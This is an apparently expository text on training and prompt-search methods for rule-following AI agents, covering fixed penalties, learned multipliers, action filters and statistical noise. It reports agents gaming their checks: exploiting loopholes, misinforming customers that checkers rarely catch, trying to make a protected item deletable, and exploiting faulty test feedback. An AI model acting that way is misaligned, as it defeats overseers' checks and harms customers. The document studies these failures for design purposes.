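Training with learned multipliers doesn't necessarily settle on a policy that meets the limit. Suppose the optimiser can choose only between the careful refund policy, with a violation rate of 2%, and the shortcut, with 30%. The shortcut scores higher whenever λ is below 0.71. Each batch with the shortcut raises λ by 1.00. The optimiser then uses the careful policy for eight or nine batches, each lowering λ by 0.12, until λ falls below 0.71 and the shortcut returns. The violation rate averages 5%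 over the whole run, which is exactly the limit, but a designer who stops at the wrong moment deploys an agent that breaks rules in 30% of episodes. Real training changes the policy more gradually, so the swings are usually smaller, but testing saved versions of the agent is safer than relying on the last one.

### What happens with a limit of zero

For a critical rule, the natural limit on the violation rate is zero. λ can then never decrease, because the violation rate can't fall below that limit. It grows with every batch that contains a violation, and a language model that can make the forbidden call always has a nonzero probability of making it.

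Early mistakes therefore have a permanent effect. If an untrained refund agent breaks a rule in 30% of episodes for its first 30 batches, λ rises from 1 to 37 at a step size of 4. Above 32.5, declining almost everything is the best of the three policies in the earlier example. If the agent then stops acting, it commits no more violations, but λ does not fall. Later, λ may rise too slowly. A violation rate of 0.1% adds only 0.004 per batch, so λ takes 250 batches to rise by 1.

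Designers can cap the multiplier λ, but once it reaches the cap it is a fixed penalty again. Dong and colleagues, who use a cap of 10 in their prompt search, saw this when they tightened the limit on excess tool calls for an airline agent. With a limit of 100%, the multiplier was left at 2.5 and the agent stayed within the limit, with an excess of 80%. With a limit of 50%, the multiplier reached the cap, but the excess rose to 92% and requests for human help rose from 20 to 95 per 100 conversations.

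Girgis and colleagues instead make the weights on the reward and all the constraints add up to 1. When the agent exceeds a limit, the weight on that constraint grows and the other weights shrink. They warn that a limit the agent cannot meet could stall progress on the other constraints. With a limit of zero, every measured violation would shift more weight away from the task reward. Training would move towards using only the penalty, which left Li and Shi's theorem-proving agents inactive.

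A small positive limit avoids endless growth, but it permits violations up to that level. The limit also applies only to the average, so a 5% limit on the refund desk allows the agent to break a rule for half of the customers in a group that makes up a tenth of all requests, if the agent treats everyone else correctly.

### Gates, fixed weights and multipliers in a driving test

Girgis and colleagues compared these approaches on NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark for self-driving cars. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model plans the next four seconds of driving from a traffic scene. The benchmark's own score is a gate. It averages measures such as progress and comfort, then sets the result to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light.

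One model trained directly on this gated score. Others trained on a weighted sum of progress, comfort and rule-keeping, with the traffic-light rule left out because the model almost always obeyed it. With learned multipliers, each of the remaining three rules had a violation limit of 1%. The first test stage used 450 real scenes. The second used 5,462 synthetic scenes in which the car often started from an awkward position and had to correct its course.

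| Training objective | Score, stage 1 | Score, stage 2 | Stayed on drivable area, stage 1 | Progress, stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Gated score | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.445 | 0.347 | 62.5% | 0.968 |
| Hand-tuned fixed weights | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Learned multipliers | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |
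| Learned multipliers with a critic | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 0.721 |

The rows for hand-tuned weights and for learned multipliers without a critic give results for the versions that normalised each signal separately. When Girgis and colleagues instead combined the rewards before normalising them, the learned multipliers still reached 0.743 in stage 1, so most of the gain there came from adjusting the weights.

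The model trained on the benchmark's gated score did worse on that score than the starting model. It made more progress but caused more collisions. Girgis and colleagues attribute the poor result to the gated score giving no signal when an attempt breaks any rule. GRPO's normalisation may have made this worse by magnifying small differences in progress and comfort among attempts that all kept the rules. Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained on the gated score with a critic also fell below the starting model in both stages.

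Multipliers have an advantage over any fixed weights because they adjust automatically when the model starts violating a different limit, a change that a designer with fixed weights would have to anticipate. In the training record, most of the weight at first went to staying on the drivable area. After about 2,500 steps, the model had met that limit but was colliding more often, and the weight moved to collisions.

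The 1% limits didn't hold in the test scenes, where the model left the drivable area in about 7% of scenes in stage 1 and 17% in stage 2. The same happened on a smaller scale with the maths problems from the earlier comparison. All three models met their targets for correct answers on the training problems (75%, 90% and 95%) but fell 4 to 10 percentage points short on the test problems. A multiplier is adjusted in response to violations in training, so it cannot enforce a limit on new tasks. The driving results also have no repeated runs or error bars. The gap between 0.774 and 0.445 is probably too large to be chance, but the order of the two multiplier methods is uncertain and reverses in stage 2.

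### Learned multipliers in prompt search

Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to prompts. Their method, CAPO, scores each prompt by its success rate minus a weighted sum of how far each cost exceeds its limit. In its usual setup, the search runs for up to six rounds:

1. It tests the prompts in its pool and selects four to rewrite, favouring those with high scores.
2. A language model rewrites them, using records of failures, criticism for each limit and the current multipliers.
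3. The search tests the new prompts and measures the costs of the highest-scoring one.
4. It raises the multiplier for each limit that this prompt exceeds and lowers the others.
5. It keeps the six best prompts for the next round.

The multipliers thus affect both which prompts survive and what the rewriting model tries to fix. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues put the limits into the rewriting instructions but left out the iterative updates. The resulting airline prompt had a tool excess of 207%, almost twice the 105% limit.

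The tests of CAPO covered airline, retail and telecoms customer service with two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, giving six settings. The limits applied to requests for human help, excess tool calls and prompt length. CAPO found a prompt that met every limit in all six settings. GEPA and an older method called APO, which both used a fixed score with every weight set to 1, each found one in a single setting. The starting prompt also met every limit in one setting. A search based on Pareto ranking failed in all six, because a prompt can be Pareto optimal and still exceed a limit.

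CAPO had a higher success rate than the starting prompt in four settings and the same rate in one. In the sixth, the airline desk with GPT-5.1, success fell from 55% to 45% as the agent came within its limits. GEPA reached 65% there, but its tool excess was 152%, over the limit of 80%.

The count of six against one overstates how certain CAPO's advantage is. Dong and colleagues evaluated each prompt on 20 airline tasks or 40 tasks in the other domains. One of CAPO's passes was a tool excess of 104.9% against the limit of 105%, with a standard error of about 9 points. Several of the other methods' failures were just as narrow. A variant of CAPO that used the same multipliers but chose which prompts to rewrite differently met all the limits in only three settings, so the multipliers alone don't explain the result. The fixed-score methods used only equal weights and might do better with tuned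 ones. Still, CAPO met every limit in all three domains with a smaller open model, while APO did so in one and GEPA in none.

Learned multipliers depend on accurate cost measurements. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the costs CAPO used for its updates, the airline and telecoms prompts exceeded their limits, while the retail prompt stayed within its limits under mild noise.

Another of their experiments included a limit closer to a critical rule: a chatbot could comply with at most 5% of harmful requests. The chatbot complied with 0.8% of 128 requests under the starting prompt, none under CAPO's prompt and 3.1% under the prompt from CAPO's variant. These differences amount to only a few requests, but even an increase from 0.8% to 3.1% is within the limit. The search does not reward preventing violations that the limit allows.

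### Blocking the forbidden action

Software around the agent can refuse a forbidden action, as CXBench does with unconfirmed business actions. For that rule, the size of λ, the sampling error of a test and GRPO's normalisation then no longer matter. The optimiser maximises task reward over the remaining actions.

A filter works only if the software can recognise a violation before it happens, whereas a penalty can use the full record of an episode, including what the action led to. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* criticises a design in which a supervisor selects the permitted actions in advance, because such a supervisor can't learn from the consequences and the agent may do what only seems to comply with the rules. On the refund desk, a filter could block any payment without an earlier eligibility check. The agent could still run the check and ignore the result, unless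 the filter also compares the payment with the authorised sum. Even then, if the agent looked up the wrong order, the payment could match the authorised sum and still be wrong.

The agent also doesn't learn how to succeed without an action just from having it blocked. Li and Shi's agent learned the permitted way to change the protected file only after they added an example of it. An error message that names the missing step would help more than a silent refusal.

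The designer must also decide how to score a blocked attempt. If it carries no penalty, the agent may keep trying forbidden actions and rely on the filter to stop them, which becomes dangerous if someone later runs the agent without the filter. Counting each blocked attempt as a violation discourages the agent from trying, while the filter prevents the harm. A moderate λ may then be enough, because the penalty no longer has to prevent every violation of that rule by itself.

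## How a score can rise while violations continue

Fixed penalties, gates and learned multipliers all act on the violation flag, so none of them discourages conduct that leaves the flag at 0. The flag stays at 0 when an agent follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose, when the checker misses a violation, and when the agent causes harm that no rule covers. A short test can also make an agent look safer than it is, because it may not include rare violations. Raising λ helps compensate for missed violations as long as the checker keeps catching the same share of all violations. It does little or nothing about loopholes, harm that no rule covers, or tests too short to reveal rare violations.

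### Loopholes

Suppose the refund desk also handles complaints, and the task reward is 1 if the agent closes a complaint the same day. A critical rule forbids closing a complaint without a reply. The agent can look into the complaint before replying, close it without replying, or send a stock reply and close it.

| What the agent does | Closed the same day | Violation flag | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
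| Investigates, then replies | 80% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Closes without a reply | 95% | 1 | 0.95 − λ |
| Sends a stock reply | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |

Any positive λ makes the stock reply the best choice. An agent that used to close complaints without replying now has a higher score and a violation rate of zero, but customers are hardly better off. The remedy is to change what the flag measures. If the rule requires a reply that reports the result of an order lookup, the stock reply becomes a violation, and any λ above 0.15 makes investigating the best choice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a similar example in which an agent calls a search tool but guesses the answer. An agent could do this without violating a rule that only required a search.

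*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tests how readily optimisation finds loopholes in 72 simulated settings called SocioHack. Thirty-two of them reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain planted loopholes, and the remaining 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds. A 30-billion-parameter language model reads the rules and the scoring system, then writes a plan intended to score well, with no instruction to look for loopholes.

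Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of plans for one setting.
2. A second language model acts as a simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The model in training sees neither the list nor the rules for the consequences.
3. A plan that breaks any of the rules added so far earns nothing. Other plans earn more the higher they rank in their group, and those that beat the best score so far earn a bonus.
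4. Dr. GRPO, the version without division by the standard deviation, updates the model.
5. The system writes a new rule against each successful loophole and adds it to the next prompt.

In the historical settings, the trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes that the authorities later closed, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one of those loopholes. In the US drug patent setting, the first loophole it found had let manufacturers delay the same generic competitor by 30 months more than once, until Congress closed it in 2003.

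The paper compares training with three methods that used the same number of plans but left the model's weights unchanged. The table gives the share of known loopholes each method found.

| Method | Historical | Planted | Planted, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompt repeatedly, adding new rules | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Combine and alter earlier plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
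| Train with reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Training did best on the historical settings, but the untrained model found most of those loopholes too, and training had no advantage on the planted ones. The model evidently had much of the ability before training. It may also have read about the historical loopholes, which are public, but memory of real cases explains less of the results in invented worlds.

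The scoring systems already include penalties, such as 10 points when a social-media platform removes a post and 100 when it suspends the account. To test the effect of penalty size, the researchers multiplied every penalty by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20, left the gains unchanged and repeated the training in all 32 historical settings. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed the share of loopholes the model eventually found. Even at 20 times the original penalties, it found most of the loopholes. This fits the complaints example, because a plan that avoids every penalised outcome loses nothing when the penalties grow.

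The sweep doesn't rule out an effect of penalty size, though. The reward depends on a plan's rank, so once a penalty has pushed a plan to the bottom of its group, a larger one doesn't change the reward. The main measure also counts a loophole as found if even one plan exploits it, so a larger penalty could make the model exploit loopholes less often without lowering that measure.

Changes to the training procedure did little better. In three of the historical settings, making the model's plans less varied lowered the share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%, and other adjustments had smaller effects. Adding rules was only partly effective. When the researchers extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, the best scores mostly came early, so the new rules probably reduced the scores that loopholes could achieve. But the model kept finding loopholes, between 12 and 65 per setting,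 and later plans often kept the old mechanism while following the wording of the new rules.

All these figures depend on one commercial language model, which both simulated the institution and judged whether a plan matched a known loophole. Human reviewers accepted about 90% of the simulator's interpretations of plans. The judge agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs, but some of its errors were counting plans as matches when they only did what the later amendment required. The trained model wrote plans instead of using tools, and the simulator is far simpler than a real institution. The paper therefore presents its results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of real-world damage.

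### Missed violations

If a checker catches only a share d of violating episodes and never flags a clean one, the effective penalty falls from λ to λd. The designer can compensate by raising λ. To keep the careful refund policy ahead of the shortcut, λ must be above 0.71 if the checker catches every violating episode, above 1.43 if it catches half, and above 7.1 if it catches a tenth.

This calculation assumes that d stays the same when the policy changes. But a checker usually catches some kinds of violation more easily than others, so d depends on which kinds the agent commits. Suppose the checker catches 90% of the violations that appear in the tool log and 10% of false statements to customers. The careful and shortcut policies commit both kinds equally often, so d is 0.5 for both policies. The designer sets λ = 2, so a violation lowers the score by 1 point on average. The search then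 finds a policy that uses its tools correctly but often misinforms customers.

| Policy | Success | True violation rate | Flagged rate | Score at λ = 2 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 2% | 1% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Shortcut | 0.90 | 30% | 15% | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Misinforms customers | 0.82 | 30% | 3% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

At λ = 2, replacing the shortcut policy with the new one raises the score from 0.60 to 0.76 and cuts the flagged rate from 15% to 3%, while the true violation rate stays at 30%. The new policy still scores highest when λ is doubled to 4. The careful policy scores highest only when λ exceeds 6, more than four times the value the designer calculated from d = 0.5.

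The average deduction is λdv, where λ is the penalty for each detected violation, d is the fraction of violations the checker detects, and v is the true violation rate. Halving d therefore raises the score as much as halving v. Increasing λ makes both changes more valuable, and the optimiser makes whichever is easier to find. If the checker never catches a certain kind of violation, no value of λ can deter it.

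The designer must therefore re-estimate d for each new version of the agent, for example by having people read a random sample of the episodes that the checker passed. About 28% of the unflagged episodes from the policy that misinforms customers contain a violation, so a sample of 20 would typically include five or six with violations.

A language model can judge conduct that no simple program can recognise, but Li and Shi warn against using such a judge to decide what training penalises. They argue that the agent can then learn to satisfy the judge instead of the rule. When the trained model judged its own actions, it also identified violations that were obvious from a single action but almost never those that depended on earlier events, such as overwriting a file it hadn't read. Neither telling it the rules nor using a larger model fixed this.

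A judge can also fail even if it catches every violation. The self-judging model caught every violation that the rule-checking program caught but still failed, which Li and Shi blame on false alarms. Keeping the model fixed during training made almost no difference. This supports their warning only indirectly, because the agent learned nothing from the judge's penalties rather than learning to exploit its mistakes.

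A larger λ would increase the points lost to each false alarm. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of clean episodes in which the agent acts, and none in which it does nothing, then at λ = 10 an agent that acts and follows every rule loses an average of 0.2 points per episode to false alarms, while one that does nothing loses none.

Li and Shi's results support using a judge for audits. On airline tasks where the agent had broken none of the programmed rules, the model's self-criticism predicted failures with an F1 score of 0.63, against 0.23 for more specific programmed rules. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) But when the same self-criticism served as the training reward, the average task reward went from 0.01 to 0.00 over 20 rounds, while training on task reward alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50.

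### Harm outside the listed rules

A flag can also be accurate and free of loopholes but cover too few kinds of violation. Suppose a social-media agent's score is the engagement its posts attract, minus 10 points if it reveals private data. If insulting posts attract more engagement, they raise R and leave V at 0. Raising λ from 10 to 1,000 makes the agent more careful with private data but has no effect on the insults.

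An agent can drift towards such harm during use, without any change to the model's weights, because of feedback that accumulates in its context. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, say it has occurred when an agent's behaviour later in a run is more helpful for its goal but less safe than at the start.

In one test, a language model repeatedly revised a tweet to attract more engagement, and an automated tool measured how toxic each version was. In the other, an agent completed tasks with simulated tools, where mistakes could leak private data or lose money, and GPT-4 judged whether the agent had behaved unsafely.

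One agent had to delete every item on a to-do list with "Test" in its title. When the software reported that one item was protected and could not be deleted, the agent tried to change the item's status to make it deletable. The software blocked this too. A flag for deleting protected items would have stayed at 0, since the agent never deleted one. Wan and colleagues still count the attempt as unsafe, and a designer who agreed would need a rule against altering protected items.

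Wan and colleagues' own method, LCO, prompts the model before each task to list three to five safety constraints that the user may have left out. The model then generates several candidate actions or texts, combines the better ones and alters the worse ones, and GPT-4o picks the candidate that best balances safety and effectiveness. If every candidate breaks a constraint, the agent stops. Wan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising task reward minus side effects. This resembles a penalised score with λ = 1, except that the side effects are not limited to violations of rules written in advance.

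| Model | Runs with rising toxicity, ordinary agent | With LCO | Unsafe tool use, ordinary agent | With LCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 54.5% | 46.2% | 31.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4 | 76.0% | 36.7% | 22.2% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 42.9% | 21.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85.0% | 52.6% | 33.1% | 6.3% |

If toxicity only fluctuated at random, it would trend upwards in about half of the runs. Three of the ordinary agents were well above half, and LCO brought all four models close to half or below. Helpfulness ratings on the tool tasks changed little. With GPT-4, for example, they fell from 7.57 to 7.28.

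The toxicity results probably make LCO look better than it is, because LCO rated candidate tweets with the same automated tool that Wan and colleagues later used to evaluate the results. With GPT-3.5, an instruction to put safety before the task gave the same rate of unsafe tool use as LCO and a much higher helpfulness rating. The size of LCO's improvement is also uncertain, because a separate comparison in the same paper gives its rates of unsafe tool use as 2.1% for GPT-3.5 and 0.7% for GPT-4, instead of 7.0% for both.

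In that comparison, listing the constraints without searching for better actions lowered the rates to 7.1% and 2.1%. Most of the benefit on tool tasks may therefore come from thinking about missing rules in advance, which a designer can also do before writing the violation flag. Listing the constraints also takes far fewer tokens than the full method, which used nearly seven times as many per task as an ordinary agent when it generated five candidates at each step.

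Agents can behave unsafely more often when their tools fail. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the ordinary GPT-3.5 agent's rate of unsafe behaviour was 10% when the simulated tools never failed and 32% when they could fail up to twice per run. With up to three failures, the rate dropped to 8%, perhaps because the agent gave up sooner. GPT-4 showed no such rise. Still, a designer who tests an agent only with tools that always work could miss some of the harm it causes.

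The problem has persisted in newer models. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test cases as feedback on their code, and even the latest models it tested often exploited it instead of sticking to the original task. Adding faulty feedback to the training data reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

### Luck in small tests

Even when the flag is accurate and covers everything that matters, a short test may miss a candidate's violations. A candidate that breaks a rule in 2% of episodes has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing 50 episodes without a violation. By the statistical rule of three, a clean record over n episodes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 3/n. This upper limit is about 6% for 50 episodes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes.

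A large penalty turns this uncertainty into a very noisy score. The standard error of the penalty term, which measures how much it typically varies from one test to another, is

λ · √(v(1 − v)/n)

For λ = 10, v = 0.02 and n = 50, the standard error of the penalty term is 10 × √(0.02 × 0.98/50), or about 0.2, compared with about 0.06 for an 80% success rate over 50 episodes. Each observed violation lowers the average score by 10/50 = 0.2, as much as a fall of 20 percentage points in success. A candidate's score can therefore depend more on whether it happens to have no violations or one than on how well it does the task.

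The problem gets worse when an optimiser picks the best of many candidates. Suppose a prompt search compares one careful prompt, which succeeds in 70% of episodes and never breaks a rule, with 20 hurried prompts that each succeed in 80% and break a rule in 2%. At λ = 10, the careful prompt's true score is 0.70 and each hurried prompt's is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. If the search tests each prompt on its own 50 episodes, about seven of the hurried prompts will show no violations. The best of those seven will typically score about 0.88, so the search will almost certainly choose it. Its measured score will be about 0.28 higher than its true score.

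Statisticians know this as the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate exceeds its true gain on average, when the test set is fresh:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. The factor κ grows with the number of candidates, because more candidates mean more chances of a large lucky error. It is about 1.87 for 20 candidates with normally distributed errors. The hurried prompts are equally good, so h² is 0. With σ at about 0.21, the formula gives an overstatement of 0.39. The overstatement in the example is smaller, at 0.28, because a prompt can't have fewer than zero violations, which limits how much luck can improve its penalty term.

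The same paper shows that a search can make this mistake with a single candidate if it accepts any change that appears to help. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true score by 0.2, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The search accepts the rewrite about 16% of the time. In those cases the measured change is about 0.31 too high on average, so the rewrite appears to raise the score by about 0.11.

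Raising λ doesn't solve the problem. A prompt with no observed violations gets the same score at every λ, so one of the lucky hurried prompts still has the highest score at λ = 1,000. The larger penalty lowers only the scores of the hurried prompts whose violations were observed. It also increases the standard error in proportion to λ, to about 2 points at λ = 100, twice the full range of the task reward.

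Noisy measurements can also distort a search that adjusts λ as it runs. This happened when Dong and colleagues added random errors to the cost measurements in CAPO, their prompt search. The errors affected the multiplier updates and the decisions about which prompts met the limits, but not the ranking of prompts or the final evaluation. The table shows the results for two noise levels, given as the standard deviation of the added errors, on a scale where a tool excess of 100% counts as 1.

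| Domain and limits | Noise | Success | Tool excess | Human requests per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (105% excess, 35 requests) | None | 45% | 104.9% | 5 |
| | 0.5 | 50% | 123.0% | 25 |
| | 2.0 | 45% | 150.8% | 15 |
| Retail (50% excess, 15 requests) | None | 55% | 44.1% | 12.5 |
| | 0.5 | 57.5% | 46.2% | 10 |
| | 2.0 | 52.5% | 61.8% | 10 |
| Telecom (250% excess, 65 requests) | None | 50% | 34.0% | 62.5 |
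| | 0.5 | 42.5% | 226.5% | 75 |
| | 2.0 | 32.5% | 300.0% | 62.5 |

With added noise, five of the six prompts exceeded a limit. On the airline tasks, mild noise produced a prompt that had a higher success rate but used more tool calls than the limit allowed.

Noise can matter a lot in CAPO because the search multiplies each measured excess by 4 before adding it to the multiplier. An error of 0.5 in the measurement therefore moves the multiplier by 2. The multipliers start at 1 and can't exceed 10, so a few errors can leave one far too low or far too high.

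The results for any single domain are less clear, since each row is one prompt in a small test. The airline prompt only just met its tool limit without noise, so its failure with mild noise could be chance. The noise was also large compared with the sampling error of a rare violation. A 2% violation rate measured over 50 episodes has a standard error of 0.02, which would move the multiplier by 0.08. Tool excess is a noisier measure, with standard errors between 0.05 and 0.65 for the airline prompts that Dong and colleagues evaluated.

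More episodes reduce all of these errors, but slowly, because halving a standard error takes four times as many episodes. The designer can save effort by using small tests to discard poor candidates and a large one for the candidate selected. The large test must use new episodes. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that selecting and evaluating on the same data causes the bias, even when nobody trains the model. A hurried prompt that got through its first 50 episodes by luck has a 0.2% chance of getting through 300 new ones without a violation. If the designer runs the large test on many candidates and again picks the best, that prompt's score will also be too high.
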